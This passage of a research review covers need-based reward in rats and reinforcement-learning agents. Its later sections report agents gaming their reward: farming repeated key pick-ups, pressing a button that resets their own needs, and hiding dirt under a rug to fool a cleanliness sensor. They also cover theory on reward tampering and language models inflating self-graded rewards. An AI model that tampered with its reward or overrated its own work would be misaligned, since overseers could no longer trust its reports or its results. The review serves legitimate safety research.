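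Need-based reward alone would not help this learner. The injection would change the reward for tasting salt, but the learner could not respond to this change until it had tasted salt again.

One possible repair is to adjust the stored value according to the state of the body, as in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. In one version, the adjusted value is V + ln κ, where V is the stored value and κ is 1 in the normal state and larger during a shortage. A κ of 4.5 would raise a stored value of −1 to about 0.5. But it would also make the sugar lever more attractive, which did not happen, so the adjustment has to apply only to cues for salt. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, conclude that the rats must have learned what each lever predicted, as well as how good or bad it had been.

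### Three ways for behavior to follow a need

An agent's policy can take its need levels as inputs, alongside what it sees of the world. A commenter on *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* compares this to playing slot machines whose odds change from time to time. A colored light that shows the current odds helps the gambler choose, and a sense of hunger helps an agent in the same way. But the gambler must first learn what each color means, and an agent must likewise learn what each need level means. A network trained on mild shortages might extrapolate to a severe one, but the salt-deprived rats had no earlier shortage to extrapolate from.

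**Imagining the outcome.** An agent can learn a model of what follows what and use it to evaluate a predicted outcome afresh. The lever predicts a salty taste, which is good for a body short of salt, so the lever is worth approaching. Dayan and Berridge point out that this new value could not come from memory, because the rats had only unpleasant memories of intense saltiness. The brain must connect a salt shortage to the value of saltiness without prior experience. They revive Pavlov's idea that a cue comes to evoke some of the sensory qualities of what it predicts. This kind of prediction could be simple, since it would not require planning many steps ahead.

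**Separate values for each resource.** Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that the brain adds up separate value estimates, as in Millidge's method for steering a trained agent, with the current needs as the weights. In a situation x, let rᵢ(x) be the amount of resource i that the agent receives and mᵢ the current weight on it. Then

r(x) = m₁r₁(x) + … + m_N r_N(x),

V(x) = m₁V₁(x) + … + m_N V_N(x).

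Each Vᵢ estimates the discounted future amount of one resource and learns from its own prediction error, rᵢ(x) + γVᵢ(x′) − Vᵢ(x), where x′ is the next situation. In Millidge and colleagues' simulation of the salt experiment, the agent learns that the salt lever predicts one unit of salt. The weight on salt is −1 in training, so the lever's value is −1. When the weight changes to 0.5, the value becomes 0.5 at once. This result is useful because it shows that the value can change sign without new learning. The close match to the size of the rats' response is not evidence for the model, because Millidge and colleagues chose 0.5 to fit the rats' behavior.

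The sum is again exact only for a fixed policy. Suppose that during learning an agent turns left at a junction half the time, getting a unit of food, and right the other half, getting a unit of water. Ignoring discounting, its estimates for the junction are 0.5 for food and 0.5 for water. If it later needs only food, the formula gives the junction a value of 0.5, although the agent could now turn left every time and get a full unit. It would therefore wrongly choose another path that always gives 0.7 units of food over the junction.

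Millidge and colleagues tested the method on a 6 × 6 grid with three objects, only one of which was valuable at a time. When the valuable object changed, their agent adapted quickly but needed some retraining, probably because its estimates were approximate. It performed about as well as the successor representation, which stores how often each location leads to every other, but it stored 108 numbers instead of 1,296.

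They suggest setting each weight in proportion to the current deficit, which produces a gated reward. An agent that sums its values this way stops seeking food as soon as its deficit is zero, because the weight on every food estimate is then zero. For the same reason, it assigns no value to storing food for tomorrow, but an agent that plans with drive-reduction reward can prepare for a shortage.

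### Which mechanism do rats use?

In the comments on *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, Beren Millidge argues that the salt result shows more than a policy that takes needs as inputs. One commenter replies that it shows model-based learning, in which the animal imagines specific outcomes and how they would feel. Millidge answers that the result also fits model-free methods that adapt to changing rewards. He thinks these are more likely because evolutionarily older brain regions below the cortex can control such a basic response on their own.

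Another commenter's account falls between these positions. In it, many small learned predictors each predict something specific, such as whether the animal is about to taste salt. They send their outputs to the brainstem, where these can affect reward. The commenter calls this "vaguely akin" to Reward Bases.

Dayan and Berridge favor a model-based explanation, but they report that rats without a neocortex can still revalue what they have learned about salt, which also fits Millidge's view. This finding rules out an explanation that depends on planning in the neocortex, though a simple model elsewhere in the brain could still explain it. Millidge and colleagues accept that animals may also use model-based learning.

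The salt experiment cannot show whether rats imagine the outcome or rely on a stored amount of salt for each cue, because both explanations predict an immediate change in behavior. A two-step cue might distinguish them. Suppose a rat learns that a tone predicts a lever and the lever predicts salt, and then learns, without hearing the tone, that the lever no longer brings salt. When the rat is short of salt, the tone should lose its appeal if the rat imagines what follows each cue, but should still attract the rat if it relies on a total stored for the tone.

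Recordings of neurons that release dopamine, a brain chemical closely tied to reward learning, provide mixed evidence on whether the brain keeps separate values for different rewards. Millidge and colleagues reanalyzed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey and found that seven responded differently to cues for juice and banana. They call this preliminary support for separate values.

In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) taught rats that a tone came before a food pellet, then let them eat their fill. The dopamine response to the tone fell immediately, before any new pairing with food. But the response to the pellet did not fall, and after more pairings the response to the tone returned to its earlier level. The initial drop was about the same whether the rats had filled up on pellets or on ordinary chow, which is hard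 to explain if the drop depended on the rats imagining that particular pellet.

If dopamine carried the reward signal in these rats, satiety did not reduce the reward for eating. Salt seems to work differently. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, dopamine neurons were less active than usual when rats with enough salt tasted a salty solution, but responded strongly to it when the rats were salt-depleted. It would be hard to explain both findings with a theory in which every reward depends on need in the same way.

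### Working for food they no longer want

The salt-deprived rats changed their response to a cue at once, but learned actions often change more slowly. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier studies in which rats that had learned an action to get salt did not perform it more when salt-deprived until they had tasted salt in that state.

In devaluation experiments, researchers train an animal to work for a food, then make the food less attractive by feeding the animal until it is full or by pairing the food with illness. They then let the animal work again but deliver no food, so it cannot learn the food's new value during the test. If the animal works as hard as before, its behavior does not reflect the food's current value.

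In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets, then tested them when they were less hungry. Being less hungry had no detectable effect on the rats' pressing unless they had already eaten the pellets in that state. The rats apparently had to learn from experience that the pellets were worth less to them when they were less hungry.

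Long training can make an action harder to change. Dayan and Berridge describe extensively trained rats that kept working for a food after experimenters devalued it. A cue for the food still made them work harder, although they put their heads into the food dish less often. In a 1952 maze experiment, rats trained while thirsty kept going to the water after they became hungry, and ignored the food until they had eaten it while hungry.

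Many researchers explain such persistence as habit, in which a situation triggers an action that was rewarded in the past, whatever its outcome is worth now. A stored value works the same way. Suppose an agent has learned a value of 1 for pressing a lever, and each press carries an effort penalty of 0.1. The agent is now full but cannot observe this, and food no longer earns it any reward. With a learning rate of 0.1, the stored value falls below zero after 23 more presses. If food earns −1 when the agent is full, as it might under drive reduction, this takes only 7 presses. If the designer has switched off learning, the value never changes and the agent keeps pressing.

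The reward in this example is correct throughout, so rewriting it would be the wrong fix. The agent over-pursues because its learned behavior has not adjusted to its current need. The designer could let the agent observe its need and train it in both hungry and full states, or have it store separate values and reweight them according to its current need.

Long training does not always produce habits, however. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, trained rats on schedules that rewarded them according to how many times they pressed a lever. The rats' pressing remained sensitive to the value of its outcome, and this sensitivity seemed to grow with training. Whether a habit forms may also depend on the type of action. In another experiment, overtrained rats pressed a lever habitually but still adjusted how much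 they pulled a chain when its reward lost value.

Persistence may also have causes other than habit. Dayan and Berridge suggest that after long training, an animal may predict something tasty in general rather than a particular food. Making one food unpleasant would then do little to change the prediction. They also describe a proposal in which habits compete with a planning system. The planning system's estimate reflects the food's lost value but is uncertain in a new bodily state, so the habit, whose estimate is more certain, controls behavior until the animal tastes the food again.

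### Brain stimulation that does not satiate

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would press a lever to send a weak electric current into parts of their own brains. Olds later found that rats with electrodes in some parts of the hypothalamus would keep pressing for a day or more, until they were exhausted. Rats with electrodes at some other sites slowed down. More recent experiments have targeted dopamine neurons directly, and Dayan and Berridge report that animals readily learn actions that activate these neurons.

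A need-based account can explain why satiety does not stop this behavior. Food reduces hunger, which makes the next meal less rewarding, but the current produces a reward signal without meeting any need. Drive-reduction reward is capped only if each reward equals a real fall in drive, so the cap does not apply here. By contrast, an agent that resets a need to zero has nothing more to gain until the need grows again.

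The effect of the current depends on which signal it imitates. If it acts like a reward of 1, the stored value of pressing levels off at 1, assuming later rewards are ignored. If it instead holds the prediction error at 1 on every press, however much reward the animal already expects, a learning rate of 0.1 raises the value by 0.1 each time. The value reaches 10 after 100 presses and keeps rising, so it would eventually exceed the value of any natural reward. In either case, a designer would have to protect the reward and learning signals as well as the gauge that measures the need.

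### From animals to artificial agents

The salt experiment shows that a learner can respond correctly to a need it has never had before, but the rats had probably evolved the ability to detect salt and a tendency to value it when they were short of it. The designer of an artificial agent has to supply such links between needs and value. With Reward Bases, that means choosing the resources before training. A robot that has learned separate values for battery charge and cargo can't start to value coolant when it needs it, because it has no estimate of which situations lead to coolant.

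Animal experiments are also a poor guide to how often artificial agents will over-pursue. A rat keeps learning throughout its life, while a developer may stop updating a network's weights after training. Researchers also can't observe a rat's reward formula, so when a full rat keeps pressing a lever, they have to infer whether food is still rewarding or a value it learned earlier is driving the behavior. With an artificial agent, they can read the reward at every step, change it without changing anything else, and, in a small enough environment, calculate the best policy exactly.

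## Training experiments on repeated collection

An early experiment on over-pursuit in an artificial agent used the video game Snake. The player steers a snake around a grid, and every seed the snake eats makes it longer. The game ends when the snake runs into a wall or itself, so each seed makes later moves riskier. *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018) added a second item, called a drug, which gave more reward than a seed but lengthened the snake more.

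A seed earned 20 points and added one cell to the snake. In one version, the drug earned 30 points and added four cells. In another, it earned 120 points and added eight, and in a control version it did nothing. All the rewards were fixed. The snake started four cells long on an 8 × 8 grid, which left room for 60 more. Seeds earned 20 points per cell added, while the two drugs earned 7.5 and 15, so an agent skilled enough to fill the grid would do best by eating only seeds, though one that usually died early might do better with drugs.

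Behzadan and colleagues call behavior addictive if it pursues short-term reward at the expense of the total. Formally, eating the drug lowers the reward the agent expects from the rest of the game, but the immediate reward still makes eating it look better. They derive a condition that guarantees this: (k − 1)/γ exceeds the number of free cells, where k is the drug's reward as a multiple of a seed's and γ is the discount factor. They say that their strongest drug, with k = 6, meets the condition. But with their γ of 0.9, (k − 1)/γ is only about 5.6, far below the 60 free cells, so the experiment did not test the condition.

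The researchers trained Q-learning agents 20 times on each version. Agents with a rewarding drug scored lower than the control agents. They also ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but that difference was not significant. The lower scores could have come from faster-growing snakes or from poor learning. The researchers suggest that the agents settled into a mediocre policy that more exploration might have improved. The study therefore can't show whether the reward made over-pursuit optimal or the agents failed to learn a better policy.

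### A key, a door and three needs

Metoyer used two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. The tasks are small enough to compare what agents did with what they could have earned. In DoorKey-8x8, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. In KeyCorridorS3R1, it has 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. The agent sees a 7 × 7 area of the grid. Finishing at step t of a possible T earns 1 − 0.9t/T, so a DoorKey agent that finishes in 17 steps earns about 0.98, and one that never finishes earns nothing for the task.

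The agent also has three needs: to explore, to grasp and to open. Each starts every episode at 0.5, grows by a fixed amount g per step and stays between 0 and 1. Seeing a new view lowers the need to explore by 0.1. In DoorKey, picking up an object lowers the need to grasp to about zero, and opening or closing a door does the same for the need to open. In KeyCorridor, only picking up the key and opening the locked door have these effects. The agent's reward is the task reward plus any decrease in its squared drive.

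As with other drive-reduction rewards, picking the key up again only earns back the reward the agent lost while its need to grasp grew. A constant bonus for each pick-up isn't offset by such losses.

Metoyer trained the agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm. In each cycle, the agent acts under its current policy for 2,048 steps spread over 16 copies of the task. Part of its network, called the critic, predicts the return from each situation. PPO then estimates each action's advantage, meaning how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. It makes actions more likely if their advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, but limits how far one batch can change the policy. A small bonus for varied behavior discourages the agent from settling on one action too early. Each agent repeated this cycle until it had taken two million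 steps.

A run counted as farming if the agent did not reliably solve the task and averaged more than five rewarded repeats per episode near the end of training.

### A constant bonus against a need-based reward

The most direct comparison comes from DoorKey with advantage normalization, a PPO setting, switched off. Metoyer gave 20 agents a constant bonus for each event, and all 20 farmed it, picking up the key about 297 times per episode. That is close to the most that 640 steps allow, since each repeat takes one step to drop the key and one to pick it up. Of 40 agents with the need-based reward, half with g = 1/160 and half with g = 1/40, none farmed and all solved the task. Another 60 agents, trained with g = 1/40 and three reward sizes, also solved it without farming.

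Under the constant bonus, farming was a sensible way to maximize reward. The agents collected about 77 points of bonus per episode, or roughly 0.26 per pick-up. A pick-up of that size every two steps gives a discounted return of about 13 with γ = 0.99. Finishing the task earns less than 1 and stops the bonuses by ending the episode. The need-based return cannot exceed the starting drive of 0.75.

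The need-based reward did worse when Metoyer turned on advantage normalization. PPO then subtracts the average advantage of a group of actions from each action's advantage and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four actions have advantages of 0, 0, 0 and 0.04, the normalized values are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. Advantages of 0, 0, 0 and 4 would give the same values. A tiny reward can therefore change the policy as much as a large one when nothing important happens in a group.

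This helps when rewards are rare. With the task reward alone, 11 of 20 agents learned DoorKey with normalization and none of 20 learned it without. But normalization also let need-based agents fall into farming, and they did so more often when their needs grew faster:

| Growth of each need per step | DoorKey runs that farmed, normalization on |
|---|---|
| 1/640 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/160 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/80 | 0 of 10 |
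| 1/60 | 4 of 20 |
| 1/40 | 9 of 20, in each of two sets |
| 1/30 | 18 of 20 |
| 1/20 | 9 of 10 |

When the need to grasp grows faster, each repeated pick-up looks more rewarding. Ten steps after a pick-up, another one earns about 0.004 with g = 1/160, 0.06 with g = 1/40 and 0.25 with g = 1/20. Penalties during the wait cancel these gains, but the agent has to learn to connect the two.

### Farming that loses reward

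The need-based farmers were not maximizing their reward. Metoyer found the shortest solution for each of 200 DoorKey layouts and calculated its total discounted return. With g = 1/40, this return was at least 1.19 on every layout, well above the maximum of 0.75 for an unfinished episode.

With g = 1/20, the needs grow so fast that the shortest solution returned 0.75 or less on 35 layouts. Letting the agent drop the key and pick it up once more on the way to the goal raised the lowest return to 0.97. So a single repeat can be part of a good solution, which is one reason to count repeats over a whole episode before calling them farming.

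The agents that farmed with g = 1/20 spent 48–63% of their actions trying to pick up or drop things. Their undiscounted need-based return was between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode, so they ended with drives of about 2.0 to 2.3, much worse than the starting 0.75. They kept the need to grasp low, at an average of 0.10 to 0.33, but the need to explore averaged 0.90 to 0.96 and the need to open stayed at 1. A need cannot grow past 1, so continuing to neglect it adds no new penalties to push the agent toward the door.

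When Metoyer ran nine of these agents on the 200 layouts, none earned more reward than the best solution on any layout. Their over-pursuit came from what PPO had learned, since the reward made solving the task the better choice.

Why PPO learned this is less clear. One hypothesis was that agents start farming because they find the key before the goal. Metoyer started some agents in the goal room early in training, but 10 of 20 still farmed, compared with 9 of 20 without this help. Another hypothesis was that a formula could predict farming from the growth rate, the discount factor (γ) and the size of the reward. The formula predicted that lowering γ to 0.95 would leave at most 2 of 10 agents farming, but 7 of 10 farmed, as many as with γ = 0.99.

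At g = 1/40, training produced 27 farmers in 60 runs with normalization and none in 60 without it, so normalization clearly matters. One possible reason is that PPO's bonus for varied behavior stays the same size when normalization is off, so it can outweigh the small gains from repeated pick-ups. The entropy of the agents' policies, a measure of randomness, fits this explanation but doesn't test it. At g = 1/40, median entropy was 0.60 without normalization and 0.29 with it, where choosing among the seven actions at random would give 1.95.

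In KeyCorridor, farming appeared early in training and then faded. With normalization on, the median agent's pick-ups peaked at 8 per episode with g = 1/160, 12 with g = 1/40 and 28 with g = 1/20. Agents trained on the task reward alone peaked at about 6. By the end of training, the median was between 1.0 and 1.7 in every need-based set, and every agent solved the task. KeyCorridor was easier to learn, which may have helped agents stop farming, but the failed goal-room test in DoorKey suggests that encountering the goal early is not enough to make them stop.

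With two small tasks and essentially one configuration of PPO, these experiments can't show how common such farming would be elsewhere.

### Giving a bonus and taking it back

A designer can also limit farming by giving the agent a bonus and deducting it later. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) tested this in DoorKey-8x8 with an exploration bonus. The bonus for a square shrank with each visit during an episode (α, α/2, α/3 and so on), and visits with the key counted separately from visits without it.

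This bonus has diminishing returns, but it can still make waiting worthwhile. With α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 and a goal reward of 1, an agent that stays one extra step on a square it has just reached gets another 0.01, while the delay reduces the value of the goal by 0.005. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the extra step adds 0.0025 and the delay takes away 0.01, so waiting isn't worthwhile.

Their correction, generalized reward matching, deducts every bonus exactly once. In one version, the deduction comes ten steps after the bonus or at the end of the episode, whichever is first. It is slightly larger than the bonus to allow for discounting. With γ = 0.995, a bonus of 0.01 leads to a deduction of about 0.0105 ten steps later, which is worth exactly 0.01 at the time of the bonus. The agent then gains nothing by waiting around for bonuses. Drive reduction similarly cancels reward when a need grows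 back, but reward matching deducts the bonus on a schedule, regardless of what the agent needs.

With α = 0.02 and γ = 0.995, agents with the uncorrected bonus took 60.5 steps per episode on average. The ten-step correction cut this to 37.1. Without any bonus, agents failed to learn the task and averaged 635 steps. With the smaller α and γ, where agents don't benefit from waiting, the uncorrected bonus slowed them only slightly, from 35.9 steps without a bonus to 37.3 with it.

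Some corrected agents also failed. In one version, the correction deducted all the bonuses on the last step. Forbes and colleagues explain that this can teach an agent to avoid the end of the episode, where the goal is. With α = 0.02 and γ = 0.995, agents trained this way averaged 636 steps, although the correction provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Subtracting the average bonus at every step made the final deduction smaller and reduced the average to 51.8 steps.

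Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, tested reward matching more widely, on five MiniGrid maps with ten training runs per combination of map and method. They used three bonuses, for rarely seen views, random behavior and events the agent predicted badly. On DoorKey-8x8, agents without a bonus failed in two of ten runs. The bonuses helped agents reach a high task reward sooner, but reward matching delayed this. On a larger version, only agents with the bonus for rarely seen views learned the task, in four of ten runs without matching and six of ten with it.

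On a map with four connected rooms, most bonuses lowered the task reward, and agents spent too long wandering within rooms. The researchers compared how often agents trained with and without a bonus visited each square. A score of 0 means the visit patterns were identical, and 2 means they did not overlap. Matching brought the pattern closer to that of agents without a bonus in only 5 of 12 comparisons.

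On a map with a red and a blue door, for example, it lowered the random-behavior bonus's score from 0.99 to 0.55. On DoorKey-8x8, it raised the score of the bonus for badly predicted events from 0.31 to 0.49. A high score is weak evidence of reward hacking, because the agents without a bonus often had poor policies too. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues conclude that a guarantee about the best policy may not help much if training ends before the agent gets close to that policy.

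### Agents that learn to feed themselves

Every episode in the MiniGrid experiments had a task to finish, but in other simulations the agent's main purpose is to look after its needs. Laurencon and colleagues placed an agent in a closed area with four hidden resources at fixed points. It had to keep up its stores of these resources, rest its muscles and sleep. It started with no knowledge of the area or of how its own body worked. After training, it predicted the lowest future drive near whichever resource it was short of, so it had learned where to go for each need.

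In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024), a simulated four-legged animal had to balance two nutrients, red and blue. Its network directly controlled eight joints, so it had to learn to walk as well as to choose food. Each red or blue ball raised the matching nutrient by 0.1, and each nutrient fell by 0.00015 per step, so one ball offset about 667 steps of loss. The animal died if either nutrient moved more than 1 unit from its setpoint. Its reward was 100 times the fall in a squared drive, minus small costs for poor posture and effort.

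After 500 rounds of PPO, the animals chose food according to what they lacked. The researchers then switched off learning and gave them only balls containing the same mixture, so no choice of balls could keep both nutrients at their setpoints. In each 8,000-step test, an animal used 1.2 units of each nutrient. If the food contains twice as much red as blue, the drive is lowest when the animal eats 1.44 units of red and 0.72 of blue, which leaves it with 0.24 units too much red and 0.48 too little blue. Eating past the red setpoint is not over-pursuit here, because the extra food also reduces the larger blue deficit.

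Over 20 tests for each mixture, the animals generally ate close to the amounts this kind of compromise predicts. Yoshida and colleagues could also shift the compromise by changing the weights in the drive. When they increased the weight on blue relative to red from 1:1 to 16:1, the animals tolerated larger errors in red. The averages leave out animals that died before 8,000 steps, so they make the regulation look somewhat more reliable than it was. The study also had no animals trained on a fixed food reward, so it shows that need-based agents can regulate themselves in a fairly demanding world, but not how much the need-based reward contributed.

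The animals did overeat when the food was mostly red, ending up with more red nutrient than the compromise predicts. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that a habit from training caused this. An animal short of blue had learned to look for blue balls, and it kept doing so in the test, where blue balls contained mostly red nutrient. It could observe both nutrient levels correctly, and the drive still penalized the surplus, but learning was switched off, so it could not learn that blue balls had changed.

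## Training experiments in which the agent can reset its own needs

A farming agent still has to pick up a key to earn its reward. Metoyer also gave some agents a way to earn the same relief without touching anything. MiniGrid agents have seven actions, and the seventh, "done", normally has no effect in either task. In these runs, "done" set the needs to explore, grasp and open to zero, and the agent earned the whole fall in drive as reward.

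A press on the first step earns a reward of 0.75, the whole starting drive, and pressing again immediately earns nothing more. If the needs grow by 1/160 per step, a press 20 steps later earns about 0.05, which only offsets what the agent lost while the needs grew.

| Task, need growth per step, advantage normalization | Solved with the button | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 1/160, on | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
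| DoorKey, 1/160, off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40, on | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40, off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor, 1/160, on | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In DoorKey, 2 of 80 agents solved the task when the button was present, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The nine that failed without the button were farming. Metoyer had predicted that 6 of the 20 KeyCorridor agents would solve the task despite the button, but none did.

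In the four DoorKey settings, the median agent pressed the button on 6%, 10%, 27% and 19% of steps, so the agents did not simply press it over and over. An agent choosing at random among the seven actions would press it on 14% of steps. The agents picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14–17% of them, and their episodes usually ran close to the 640-step limit. The median entropy of their policies was between 1.84 and 1.94, compared with 1.95 for completely random choice.

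This near-random behavior still earned almost all the available need-based reward. When Metoyer replayed the trained DoorKey agents on 200 layouts, their median need-based return was between 0.694 and 0.722, or 93–96% of the 0.75 cap. Metoyer therefore describes the result as PPO failing to learn the task, which is more accurate than saying it learned to tamper.

### The best policy presses the button and finishes the task

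Pressing the button takes one step and doesn't affect the key or the door, so an agent can earn rewards for both the press and the task. The median DoorKey layout takes 17 steps to solve. If needs grow by 1/160 per step, an agent that presses once and then solves this layout earns 0.75 for the press and about 0.82 for the task after discounting. It loses at most 0.03 as its needs grow back, for a return of about 1.55. An agent that never solves the task cannot earn more than 0.75.

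Metoyer compared such routes on 200 sampled layouts of each task. On every layout, at least one route that solved the task earned more than the cap. The best routes that used the button did so once or twice and earned at least 1.46. The trained DoorKey agents earned less than half that.

On a smaller grid with two needs, Metoyer could calculate the best policy exactly. That policy pressed the button once when needs grew by 1/160 per step and twice when they grew by 1/40, and it reached the goal within 13 steps. Having the button raised the best possible return by only 0.012 at the slower rate and 0.048 at the faster one, so an agent that already knows how to solve the task gains very little from it.

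Metoyer ran the check on 200 layouts after training. The check assumes that the agent can see the whole grid. The trained agents saw only part of it, but most of those without the button still solved DoorKey. An agent with the button could have done the same by never pressing it, so the limited view does not explain the failure.

### Worse than having no need signal

In DoorKey with normalization on, 11 of 20 agents solved the task with the task reward alone. Adding the need-based reward, with needs that grew by 1/160 per step, raised this to 20 of 20, but adding the reset button as well cut it to 1 of 20. The result was similar in KeyCorridor, where all 20 agents solved the task with the task reward alone and none did with a need signal they could reset.

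Without the button, the need-based reward helps because the agent gets reward for picking up the key and opening the door, which both lead towards the goal. Metoyer found that agents whose needs never grew back learned about as fast, so the benefit seems to come from these first rewards rather than from the needs growing back.

The button removes most of this guidance. An agent that picks up the key when its need to grasp is at 0.5 earns 0.25. If it pressed the button ten steps earlier, the need has grown back to only about 0.06, and picking up the key earns about 0.004. This could explain why, with normalization off, agents with the button failed to solve DoorKey, as did agents trained on the task reward alone, but it does not explain why agents with the button did worse than those trained on the task reward alone when normalization was on.

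### An untested explanation

Metoyer suggests that an agent acting almost at random already collects most of the capped reward, because it presses the button often enough by accident. Metoyer did not measure a random agent, but the reward formula gives an estimate. When needs grow by 1/160 per step, an agent that presses on one step in seven, and never relieves its needs in any other way, would earn about 0.69, or 92% of the cap. The trained agents earned 0.69 and 0.71. When needs grow by 1/40 per step, random pressing would earn about 0.55, and the trained agents earned 0.70 and 0.72.

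On this account, the agent mostly has to learn from the need-based reward when to press. The logs are consistent with this. With normalization on, the median agent was pressing on 25% of steps (slower growth) and 71% of steps (faster growth) after 200,000 steps of training, before settling at 6% and 27%. Finally, Metoyer suggests that normalization worsens the problem because relief arrives often and the goal reward rarely, so relief sets the scale for the rewards PPO trains on, including the occasional success.

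Of the 80 DoorKey agents with the button, 79 reached the goal at least once, and the median agent first did so after about 27,000 steps. Of the 77 that reached it and still failed, only 7 had ever achieved a success rate of at least 10% and then lost at least half of it. Most had reached the goal by chance and never learned to do so reliably. This fits Metoyer's explanation but does not test it. The part about normalization is the weakest because, with normalization off, agents failed even with the task reward alone, so that comparison could not show whether adding the button caused failure.

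Like the farming results, these results come from two small tasks and one algorithm. Metoyer did not test different sizes of PPO's bonus for varied behavior, which could matter a lot for agents that stay close to random. A software bug also left door events out of the reward during the first episode in each of the 16 copies of the task, and Metoyer could not tell how much this affected learning.

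The button was also always within reach. A robot might have to open a panel and find the right wire to reset its gauge, which it would almost never do by acting randomly. Such a robot would be less likely to fail as Metoyer's agents did, though a more capable one might tamper with the gauge on purpose.

### Putting a price on the button

Metoyer then reduced the reward by a fixed amount for each press. This experiment used DoorKey with normalization on, and needs grew by 1/160 per step.

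| Cost per press | Solved | Share of steps spent pressing | Typical episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 steps |

The estimate for random pressing suggests why a penalty of 0.1 per press made such a difference. Over a long episode, an agent that presses on one step in seven loses a discounted total of about 0.14 when the penalty is 0.01, which leaves it with a net reward of 0.55. When the penalty is 0.1, it loses about 1.43, almost twice the most it can earn from relief, so its net reward is negative.

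Metoyer expected a penalty of 0.1 for pressing the button to be too low, and predicted that 17 of 20 agents would keep pressing at least once per episode and only 3 would solve the task. Instead, 7 kept pressing and all 20 solved it. They learned more slowly than agents without a button, with an average success rate of 0.60 over the whole of training, compared with 0.90. On the small grid, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty exceeds about 0.011. Metoyer tested no penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so it is unclear whether the agents' behavior also changes near 0.011.

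A designer can penalize tampering only if the system detects it, and may then prefer to block it instead. The penalty also has to cover every form of tampering that the agent might find. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained an agent to clean a 5 × 5 grid, with rewards based on a sensor that counted the squares without visible dirt. The agent could carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. It hid two pieces and delivered none, for a sensor score of 23 out of a possible 24.

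Osei then penalized the agent for hiding dirt and for ending a run while still carrying undelivered dirt. The new agent hid nothing and delivered two of the four pieces. The penalty may not account for all of the improvement, because Osei also trained this agent for longer and showed it examples of honest cleaning. Both agents learned on a single fixed layout.

### Changing the gauge and changing the formula

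Metoyer's button changes the numbers that go into the reward formula but not the formula. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) call this tampering with the reward function's input, and they distinguish it from tampering with the reward function itself. A robot would tamper with the input by making its battery gauge read full, and with the function by editing its reward program so that an empty battery counts as ideal.

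An agent that should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area illustrates both. In one version, stepping on certain squares changes whether rocks and diamonds earn +1 or −1, and the agent earns the most reward by making both worth +1 and then collecting both. In another, certain squares add a fake diamond to the agent's view, like a picture taped to a camera lens, and the agent earns the most reward by filling its view with fakes and walking to the goal area.

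The remedies differ too. To discourage tampering with the reward function, a designer can have the agent judge future outcomes by its current function. The agent then gains nothing directly from replacing the function, but it may still resist correction, like the agent that gained by keeping its target of 100 paperclips. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent has no motive to resist if it plans as though its current function will guide all its later actions.

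This remedy would not help with Metoyer's button, since the existing formula already treats a reset as complete relief. Everitt and colleagues suggest countering input tampering by basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of on the latest reading. An agent that remembers resetting its gauge should still believe that its battery is empty, so it would get no reward for the reset. This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent observes enough to keep them accurate.

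In Metoyer's tasks, the needs existed only as numbers in the program and did not measure a real battery, so a false reading had no later consequences. A robot that resets its battery gauge instead of recharging soon stops working. An agent might learn from that to leave the gauge alone, but the experiments do not show whether it would.

Everitt and colleagues analyze what an agent can gain by tampering, and their remedies are meant to remove that gain. In Metoyer's experiments, tampering raised the best possible return by about 0.01, yet the agent almost completely failed to learn. A designer who judged the danger by the size of the gain would have badly underestimated it.

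### Language models that set their own reward

Language models can also control their own reward, for example when developers use the grades they give their own answers as the reward in training. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tested this with two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models judged whether movie reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic and summarized news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes an output more likely when it earns more reward than the recent average.

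In the first condition, the reward was an external score of the model's answer. In the second, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but this grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's grade was the reward. Comparing the second and third conditions separates the effect of controlling the reward from any tendency of the model to overrate its own work.

When Llama's own grades set its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with accuracy of about 0.20 under external scoring. Its self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not, so more than half of the inflation occurred without any incentive. On movie reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the inflation was only about 0.20.

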